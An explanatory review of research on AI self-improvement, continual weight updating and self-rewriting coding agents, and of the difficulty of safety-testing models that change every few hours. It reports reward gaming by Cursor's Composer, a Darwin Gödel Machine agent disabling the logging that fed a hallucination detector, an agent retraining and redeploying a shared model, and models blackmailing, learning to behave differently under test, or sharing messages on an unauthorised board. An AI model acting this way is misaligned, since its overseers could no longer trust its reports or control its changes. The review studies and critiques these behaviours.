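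A repair task gives a fairer comparison. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of each model by filling eight rows of one matrix with large random numbers, after which the copies could not solve any problems. Only the largest model repaired its copy. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one, found a matrix where the ratio was 1,397, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%.

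The repair also worked beyond mathematics. On six sets of image problems, the damaged copy scored 7.3%, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. This shows that removing a fault can restore many abilities at once, but not that an edit that improves a healthy model on mathematics would help with anything else. The model also did its reasoning on undamaged weights, so the fault it was trying to fix did not impair that reasoning.

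### SELFWRITE: the edited model writes the next edit

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, did make edits accumulate. Their system, SELFWRITE, started with a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion weights and ran for five generations. Each generation had four steps:

1. The current model answers 500 fresh mathematics problems, four times each.
2. In eight separate sessions, the model studies its right and wrong answers and writes a program that builds a low-rank edit. The edit to any matrix can have a rank of at most 64 and a size of at most 10% of the matrix's own.
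3. Software scores the eight edits on 500 hidden problems, called the gate set, and adds the best one to the weights if it beats the current model.
4. The resulting model starts the next generation.

The gate set produces 2,000 answers per model, so each gain corresponds to a number of extra correct answers.

| Generation | Accuracy on the gate set | Gain (points) | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
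|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.95% | – | – |
| 1 | 75.15% | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 | 0 |

The first edit produced almost half of the total gain. SELFWRITE accepts only edits that raise the score, and it accepted none in the fifth generation. The gains did not shrink steadily, though, and two extra correct answers out of 2,000 are too few to tell a small improvement from luck.

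Choosing the best of eight edits also makes the gains look larger than they are. If all eight edits were useless and chance shifted each measured gain independently, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of the eight would still appear to gain about 1 point on average. A score inflated by chance would also raise the baseline for the next generation, which could make later edits look weaker than they were.

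Zhang and Li therefore kept another 500 problems out of the loop. On these held-out problems, with four attempts at each, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, or 11 more problems. The 1.45-point gain in accuracy is a better estimate of the improvement than the 2.50-point gain on the gate set, because the held-out problems were not used to choose the edits.

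Even this gain may be partly luck. Zhang and Li give no margin of error, but the margin was roughly 1.5 points either way in the similar test by Fan and colleagues, which used about as many problems but twice as many answers to each. If SELFWRITE's margin is similar, its held-out gain is about the smallest the test could detect. Testing on several thousand new problems would show much more clearly whether the gain is real.

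Zhang and Li also write that the editor improves together with the model it edits. This would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, but their experiment does not isolate the effect, because later editors could also read the records of earlier attempts. Those records might have helped the original model just as much. A direct test would be to have the original and fourth-generation models edit the same weights with the same records, and compare the results.

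### How the edits compare with ordinary fine-tuning

The self-rewriting and SELFWRITE experiments did not compare self-edits with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same problems. They show that edits without gradients can help, but not whether fine-tuning would have helped more.

The closest comparison is *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026), though in its experiments strong models edited a weak one. Each editor received 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or doubling a number. It then had to change a Qwen model with half a billion weights so that that model could do the task without seeing examples.

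| Method | Average accuracy over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Edits by Claude Fable 5.1, completed runs | 88.5% |
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5, completed runs | 90.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 86.5% |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation | 87.9% |

The completed edits matched fine-tuning, but the comparison favours editing. It excludes editing runs that did not finish, whereas every fine-tuning run finished. Counting the unfinished runs lowers Opus 5.5's result to 80.5%. The editing models also recognised the tasks and wrote extra examples from their own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas barred them from doing so, Gemini 4 Argon stayed within 2.5 points of fine-tuning, while GPT-6 Astra fell at least 5.5 points behind.

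The edits were also more brittle. When Skianis and Likas reworded the questions, accuracy fell to 13% with Fable 5.1's edits, compared with 48% for a rank-one change made by gradient training. Many of the edits had added a kind of switch that responded to the question's original format. Telling the models in advance that four wordings would be scored raised average accuracy across wordings from 32% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the original wording from 93% to 84%. Gemini's edits also lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points.

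*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), which covers a broader set of 42 tasks, found that strong models could write the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch. But none came close to gradient training when asked to repair a language model. The Claude models also did no better than chance at telling impossible edits from difficult ones. WeightBench strictly limits how often a model can run the network it is editing, whereas Fan and colleagues' model could run many tests, which probably helped it decide when to withdraw.

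This suggests that trial and error accounts for part of the success. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* cautions that a useful edit may come from search instead of an understanding of the weights. Fan and colleagues' model used both. It measured its internal states to choose where to edit, but most of its early edits made it worse. For someone worried about a model changing itself, how the model found an edit matters less than the result. An edit found by trial and error changes the model just as much, though its other effects may be harder to predict.

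The main practical advantage of editing without gradients is that it uses only operations a company already performs to answer users. Each session that produced Fan and colleagues' largest gains took a few hours on one chip. SELFWRITE needed eight chips, mostly because it had to generate many answers for testing.

### Who built the loop and who accepted the edits

| Question | SEAL | Self-rewriting | SELFWRITE |
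|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | The researchers, through the questions and puzzles | The researchers, who ask for more correct answers in mathematics | The researchers, through the score on the gate set |
| Who supplies the data? | The researchers supply passages and puzzles; the model writes notes or picks settings | The researchers supply problems; the model studies its own answers | The researchers supply problems; the model studies its own answers |
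| Who decides when an update happens? | The researchers' training program | The researchers start each session; the model submits or withdraws its edit | The researchers' program, once per generation |
| Who tests the result before use? | The researchers' program, with questions written by people | The model and the researchers' software, then the researchers on new problems | The researchers' software on the gate set, then the researchers on a separate test |
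| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | For about two rounds, as the notes improve | Not tested; every session starts from the original weights | Unclear; nobody compared the edited model with the original as an editor |

Self-rewriting gave the model the most control over whether an edit was accepted. Software reported how well an edit had performed, but the model decided whether to submit it. In SELFWRITE, a fixed rule determined whether an edit was accepted, and the model could not read the problems used for scoring.

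People also supplied much of the method. SELFWRITE's instructions suggest comparing the model's internal state on right and wrong answers and removing the difference, as in the small matrix example. Fan and colleagues provided a ready-made function for the same operation and told the model to start with its wrong and unfinished answers. The models chose where and how strongly to edit, but they followed a research plan that people had written and did not choose the goal of improving at mathematics.

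### How close this comes to continuous weight updating

These experiments show that a model can write a lasting change to its own weights without a training system, and that the change can improve its score on new problems. This removes one practical obstacle to continuous weight updating, because a company could let a model edit itself between conversations on the machines that already run it.

However, none of the three systems updated its weights during use. Each worked in separate sessions, and researchers could test the result before anyone relied on it, as with repeated fine-tuning. A product that learned from every user might make thousands of updates a day, but the evidence that models can sustain a long series of updates is weak. SEAL forgot earlier passages, the self-rewriting sessions never built on one another, and SELFWRITE found nothing to add in its fifth generation.

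Testing would be harder too. An edit that made the model more willing to help with a cyberattack would pass SELFWRITE's gate if it also raised the mathematics score, because the gate measures only that score. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as skill, and having a person confirm it before use. That would keep the developer in charge of each release, but the model could change only as often as people could review it.

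Zhang and Li store every accepted edit as a short program and a low-rank change, so a person can read the edit or subtract it from the weights. This makes a self-written edit easier to undo than ordinary training. Subtraction becomes less helpful as edits accumulate, because each later edit was designed for a model that already contained the earlier ones. For example, removing the second of a hundred edits would produce a model that nobody had tested.

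Some developers avoid the problem by letting agents rewrite the software around a frozen model. Cursor's maker changes the weights of its coding assistant, but with ordinary gradient training.

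## Cursor: a coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions

The company behind the code editor Cursor retrains the editor's AI models on customers' reactions several times a day. It gathers reactions for a few hours, trains on them together and then releases a new version, whereas the imaginary CodeBot adjusted its weights after every reaction.

### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reports that this amounts to more than 400 million requests a day.

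Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wanted Tab to show one only when the programmer was reasonably likely to accept it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.35 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

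The training method requires frequent releases. It uses users' reactions to a model's suggestions to estimate how the weights should change, but the estimate is valid only for the version that made those suggestions. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions before it can update the weights again. In 2025, each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

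The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790. Programmers got about as much useful help as before, with fewer interruptions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of such training in a live service.

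### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Developers mostly train such models in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is not, so Cursor added training on real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe a cycle of about five hours:

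1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards.
2. Its training system calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
3. The new version goes through several sets of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, which look for significant losses in performance.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

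The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With live training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before answers fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Live training also starts from a model that already codes well. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor took the open model Kimi 2.5, trained it further on code and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated environment, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI.

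### Tricks that Composer learned

Composer calls tools to do things like read files, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. An invalid call therefore let Composer avoid the penalty for failing a task, and it began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Jackson and colleagues also describe a second, subtler trick. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score, while a clarifying question could not. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the formula did not discourage asking too many. Composer began to ask more questions and make fewer edits, and staff changed the reward after noticing the drop in edits.

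Jackson and colleagues think live training makes such gaming more likely, because every part of the system that turns reactions into rewards can have a flaw for the model to exploit. They also think it makes gaming easier to catch, because real users have work to finish and are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. Gaming is easier to catch this way when it annoys users. Both of Composer's tricks meant less work got done, which a company can see in its usage figures. But a model that learned to praise poor code, or to help with requests it should refuse, might please its users and so improve the same figures.

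### How far this is from continuous updating

Composer's weights do not change between releases, so a programmer who corrects it may see the same mistake a minute later. Employees designed the reward and changed it when Composer gamed it, and each version has to pass tests before users receive it. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), do not count a provider's new versions as continual learning. Composer is close to the boundary, though, because its training data come directly from use and each version may last only a few hours. Jackson and colleagues do not specify whether a person or software approves each release.

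Cost is a reason to retrain one shared model instead of giving each user a personal one. Servers are more efficient when they run many people's requests through the same weights at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous requests to make full use of its chips. Serving one person with personal weights could take over 100 times as much computing for the same work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore predicts that weight updates will appear first where a company can compute them separately and share them among many users.

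An experiment from September 2026 went further than Cursor in one respect, because the AI decided to make the update. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes a single open model that ran both a coding agent and an application. The application translated plain English into an invented query language and got every test query wrong. Without mentioning training, Irregular asked the agent to make the system handle users' queries correctly. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and put the new version into service, replacing the model behind both the application and future copies of the agent.

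Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when an ordinary software fix was available. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The retraining was a step in an assigned repair, so the agent had not set its own goal. Nor is a single repair continuous updating. But the agent made decisions that, at Cursor, staff and software make.

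| Question | Tab | Composer | Irregular's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | Cursor, through the reward | Cursor, through the reward | Irregular asks for correct answers; the agent decides to retrain the model |
| Who supplies the data? | Users, by accepting or rejecting suggestions | Users, through their sessions and responses | The agent |
| Who decides when an update happens? | Cursor, every 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025 | Cursor, as often as every five hours | The agent |
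| Who tests the result before use? | Cursor's account describes no separate check | Cursor, with several sets of tests | The agent has test tools; nobody else has to approve the result |
| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Not by itself; the training method stays the same | Not by itself, though a better model may attract more users and data | Not tested, though future copies of the agent run on the changed model |

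### A two-week test of a model that changes every five hours

Suppose an outside team needs two weeks to test a model for dangerous abilities, while the developer releases a new version every five hours. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the developer will have released 67 newer versions by the time the team reports. At Tab's two-hour interval, the number would be 168. Fully testing every five-hourly version before release would take about 67 teams working in parallel, and would still delay each release by two weeks.

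A long test remains useful if the model has barely changed since, so the size and direction of the updates matter as well as their number. Suppose the tested version refuses 95% of harmful requests and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. A quick check with 500 harmful requests has a margin of error of about two points, which is too large to detect the difference between one version and the next. After 67 updates, however, the refusal rate would be 88.3%, and the same check could detect the drop if the developer compared the latest version with the one that passed the long test. If the updates moved the rate up or down at random, they would mostly cancel out and typically leave a change of less than one point.

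Composer's tests check whether a new version is worse than the previous one. Jackson and colleagues name only one of these tests, CursorBench, and do not mention any safety tests.

A model can drift steadily in one direction without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who object when a coding assistant refuses a request. Many have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant learns that objections are usually legitimate and refuses less often. It could also learn hacking skills from security researchers' sessions, and a test that only measures refusals would miss those new skills.

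The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the tested version and retesting it automatically when it exceeds the limit. It also suggests logging what the model learned, so that investigators can trace a change to its source. Patel proposes monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single check before release. Monthly inspections would still leave more than 140 Composer-style updates between them, so they would need something like the Oxford limit to catch drift in the meantime.

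Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, warns that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually and that a model may adapt to tests it sees repeatedly. The Oxford initiative adds that a model might learn to recognise the formal style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use. Evaluators would need new questions and would have to prevent the model from learning from the tests.

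The difficulty grows with the number of separate models. Chan imagines each of the 500 largest US companies having a model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Some less demanding checks might help. Software could screen answers as the model produces them, or testers could change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the behaviour stays the same. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the same traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws change. Chan doubts that these methods would be enough on their own.

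Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time, instead of treating one version as representative. Evaluators would put many copies through long periods of simulated use, pausing the learning at intervals to measure each copy's abilities and behaviour. One copy of a coding assistant might do months of simulated security work while another does web design. The results would show how ordinary use tends to change the system and how easily an attacker could change it for the worse. Evaluators could also use the results to train forecasting software that would warn staff when a released system was heading towards dangerous behaviour.

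This might not work, because small differences in experience could grow until forecasts became useless, as happens with long-range weather forecasts. A rare series of interactions could also lead to a stable pattern of bad behaviour that none of the simulated copies reached. Simulation can therefore prove that a danger exists, since one bad copy is enough, but it can't rule one out. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that make small differences shrink, and limit how much a system can learn before its next test. It is not yet known whether such methods would also learn well enough to be useful.

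Commercial pressure could make careful testing even harder. If a model improves mainly through use, its developer loses a month of learning for every month it delays release. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it to the public. A rival that released a slightly worse model at the start of such a period could have the better model by the end.

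### How a job's incentives could change a model's goals

Drift could affect a model's goals as well as its skills and refusals. In the forum series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike examine how learning during use could cause this. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three routes: the incentives of a model's job, its own reflection on its values, and spread between copies.

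Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but they have much less control over what a job rewards. Subramani and Arike point out that people who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and that salespeople often become better at manipulating others. A model that keeps learning from completed sales might change in the same way.

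In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether records of past success could have this effect. They gave seven leading models invented histories of cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each action had received. In over 60% of the new cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, even though it was bad for the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the histories were invented, the 60% figure does not indicate how often this would happen in practice.

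In another experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its context and its weights unchanged, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Repeating the test with unrelated notes of the same length would show whether the strategies caused the drop in refusals or any text that long would have.

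Training on self-generated tasks had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues trained models on Absolute Zero's self-written programming puzzles for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, even though the puzzles had nothing to do with harmful requests. Some were base models without the safety training of a finished chatbot, so the size of the decline may not carry over to commercial products. In another experiment, an agent that trained itself to use a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites.

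### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

A model that refuses less often may only have forgotten a rule. Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes misbehaviour in unrelated situations, is better evidence that training can affect something deeper. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. If a coding assistant learns during use, a company that reviews only its coding could therefore miss a change in how it treats people.

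The side effects of narrow training can also be harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked more about goblins after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, an effect nobody would have predicted from inspecting the reward.

*What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?*, a 2026 forum post, describes a related experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several models to claim that they were artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The researchers gave the models tools and put them in situations that gave them a reason to misbehave. The fine-tuning had some worrying effects, but these varied between models. A comparison version of GPT-4.1, trained without the AGI claim, blackmailed much less often than the original model. Some of the difference between the two trained versions may therefore come from the comparison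 training rather than the AGI claim.

In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on data chosen to change one particular behaviour. Users' reactions are more varied, and the good examples among them might counteract the bad ones. Nobody has shown emergent misalignment from ordinary use of a product like Composer.

### Values that an agent reconciles on reflection

An agent could also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose a company tells an agent to be honest and kind, and a customer asks for an opinion on a hopeless business plan. The agent might decide that kindness always comes first, save that conclusion in its memory and apply it to every later customer.

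Subramani and Arike expect such conflicts to lead agents to reflect on their values. Unfamiliar situations could have the same effect, because instructions may not cover them. Some developers also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

The result could be what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its many values as special cases of a simpler one. People do this too. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian, who cares above all about maximising welfare. This can lead them to care more about animals, but an extreme version of utilitarianism could justify killing everyone to end suffering.

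One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and that developers can train it not to question its instructions. Subramani and Arike reply that planning already involves asking whether a sub-goal is worth pursuing, so an agent that plans is likely to have the habit of questioning goals. It is less clear whether that habit would extend to the agent's highest-level values, and they acknowledge that several other researchers disagree.

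The evidence for this route is an argument rather than an experiment. Researchers could test it by giving two copies of an agent the same series of moral conflicts and letting only one keep notes on its conclusions. If the note-taking copy's choices in new cases moved steadily away from the other's and followed a principle in its notes, reflection would be a likely cause.

### Spread between copies

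Copies of a model can use shared memory files or weight updates to pass on what they learn. Several agents working on one project may already read and write the same file of instructions. If one recorded a harmful habit in the file, the others could adopt it without the experience that produced it.

Irregular's experiment shows how shared weights could spread a change from one agent to others. In one demonstration, an agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier, and every application and agent that used the model lost it too. *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers interacted with live agents, reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had shared messages on an unauthorised board.

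These cases show that practices and information can spread, but not that a lasting goal has done so. The forum post cites researcher Alex Mallen's argument that some goals would spread more readily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape what later copies learn, unlike one that only wants to finish today's invoices. If Mallen is right, shared memory would favour the more dangerous goals even if they were rare at first.

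### Keeping a learning model under control

Subramani and Arike think all these risks are much worse when a model can move arbitrarily far from the tested version and nobody can read what it has learned. They prefer limited changes, stored where possible as text that people can read and delete.

Text is not automatically safe, though. An agent can copy it to another computer more easily than a large set of weights. The coding agent that lost almost half its refusals had learned only through written notes, and a list of programming strategies might look harmless to a reviewer. Reviewers would therefore have to test how the agent behaves with its notes as well as read them.

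Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is fairly simple for a shared model such as Composer if the company keeps its old weights. But it also discards the useful things the model has learned since then, which would discourage a company from rolling back on weak evidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatically pausing or reversing learning when monitoring software detects trouble. Another safeguard is to limit what the model may learn from. For example, if a monitor rejected an agent's answer, the system would not use that exchange for an update.

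Developers could also repeat character training, which teaches a model stable traits such as honesty. Subramani and Arike suggest adding a little of it every day to a process like Cursor's, or about once every five versions with a five-hour cycle. This might counteract gradual drift, but it must not undo the useful learning, and nobody yet knows how well it would withstand strong incentives in the other direction.

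The Oxford initiative would prefer to separate the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. In current models, the same weights do both. A less drastic option is to identify the internal patterns behind refusals and check after each update that they remain. This could reveal damage before it affected the model's behaviour, but no tools can yet do it reliably. Lawfare notes that training during use could bring back behaviour a developer had removed, which is one reason lawmakers may need rules that still apply after release.

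Learning during use could also make models safer. When someone discovers a fault in a frozen model, its developer often adds an instruction to avoid it, and may not retrain the model for months. Cursor could count Composer's broken tool calls as failures and include the correction in the next round of training. Subramani and Arike hope that developers could correct dangerous behaviour in the same way, using the situation in which it occurred, but they caution that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach values as well. An honest agent with a good memory of its past actions could also give a fuller account of them.

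## Agents that rewrite their own software: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

A coding agent can edit its own scaffold while its model's weights stay frozen. Several research groups have built agents that do this repeatedly, with each new version starting from an earlier one.

### From proof to experiment

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an extreme form of the idea, called the Gödel machine. It rewrites its own code only after a built-in proof searcher proves that the rewrite increases expected utility, the average degree to which the machine achieves its goal. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a feasible way to build one until language-model agents arrived, and later systems dropped the proof requirement.

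Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Darwin Gödel Machine* why it is impractical to prove that a change will improve an agent. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how the agent's model was trained, so no one can prove that it will help. They therefore test each change on programming problems. Unlike a proof, a test can mislead, because a worse agent may score well by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

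The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains one simple agent that can run commands and overwrite files. Each round has five steps:

1. Software picks a parent from the archive.
2. A model reads records of the parent's failed attempts at programming tasks and proposes one general improvement. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 for this.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, producing a child.
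4. Software tests the child on 10 tasks, then on more if it works.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few working children. If a is an agent's score as a fraction and n is its number of working children, its weight in the draw is 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))), divided by 1 + n. In an archive of three agents, the chances would be:

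| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 77% |
| 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 7% |

Weak agents keep a small chance of being selected as parents because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored worse than their own parents.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

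After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a second model choose the best.

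Some of these changes also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot, however, gained only about one point with either of two other models.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a 50-task subset.

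| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that better coding agents also make better improvements. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system varied by only about two points, so luck probably does not explain the 10-point difference there. Unequal spending might explain it, since a full SWE-bench run took two weeks and about $22,000, while a run with the first agent making every edit cost about $10,000. Nobody knows how well that version would have done with the same budget.

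### A perfect score without solving the problem

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything, including reports that all tests had passed. The researchers' software added special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so finding those markers in the model's own text meant that it had made up the tool use.

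One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could not detect that the model was still making up tool use.

Zhang and colleagues report that agents gamed the detector more often when they could see its code, which was hidden in this case. The researchers found the trick by reading the agent's code change. The agent did not need a self-set goal to do this, because people had told it to raise the score. But it ranked highest in the archive, so later versions could have inherited the broken detector.

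### Improvement without test scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, ask whether a self-improvement loop needs task scores. Their system, ELITE, proposes seven changes to the current agent and makes each in a separate copy. A model then reads all seven versions and writes a new agent that combines the changes that fit together. Software checks that the new agent starts up and can call its tools, but never tests it on a programming task during the process.

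Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are averages over three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
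| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

The other two systems used the 60 Pro tasks to choose their agents, so their scores on those tasks are not held-out results. On the two benchmarks that none of the systems had used, only ELITE improved clearly. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost 27 points on Pro, but none of that gain carried over to these benchmarks.

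Most of ELITE's gain on Pro came early. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four updates together added only five points (three of 60 tasks), and two of them made the agent worse. Six of the first seven experimental copies had already scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, which suggests the starting agent had weaknesses that almost any sensible change would fix. A better-developed starting scaffold with Claude Opus 5.5 improved more gradually, from 71.7% to 83.3% over six updates.

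None of ELITE's ablations keeps the original agent as the editor, so the results do not show whether later versions were better at improving.

### Seven rewrites in eight days

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that improve other programs, such as code for training a model. In its system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites an inner agent's code. Software gives the new inner agent a fixed amount of money to spend on each research task, then scores its solutions on data the agent has not seen. The system keeps the rewrite only if the average score beats the previous best.

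The system ran for eight days without human help and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the eight-day run also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks.

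The rewritten agent follows a rule that divides its effort among five strategies, whereas the original always refined the best solution so far. The rewrites also shortened the prompts, by a factor of about 50 on two benchmarks, which left more money for further attempts. One addition was meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They acknowledge not knowing which parts of the final agent matter.

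Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving what the score stands for, fell from 55% with the starting agent to 32% with the final agent on a separate set of 38 cases. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39%. The final agent therefore hacked in about nine fewer cases than the starting agent, but only about three fewer than the engineers' agent. It also patched a scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as a repair, and it seems to be one, but an agent with that ability could also damage its own test.

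During the eight-day run, the engineers' outer agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites of the agents, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent and both models' weights did not change, so the run shows a fixed agent producing better agents.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step separately, in an "ignition test". They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Both started from the same inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps. The average final scores were 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs are too few to show that it was faster.

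### Lessons stored as text

An agent can also improve without changing its code. Zhu, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba describe one such agent, Recursa, in a 2026 paper of the same name. It keeps its weights and control software fixed and rewrites only its instructions, a library of skills, and a memory of past work. Some copies of the model attempt tasks, and others study the failures and edit this text.

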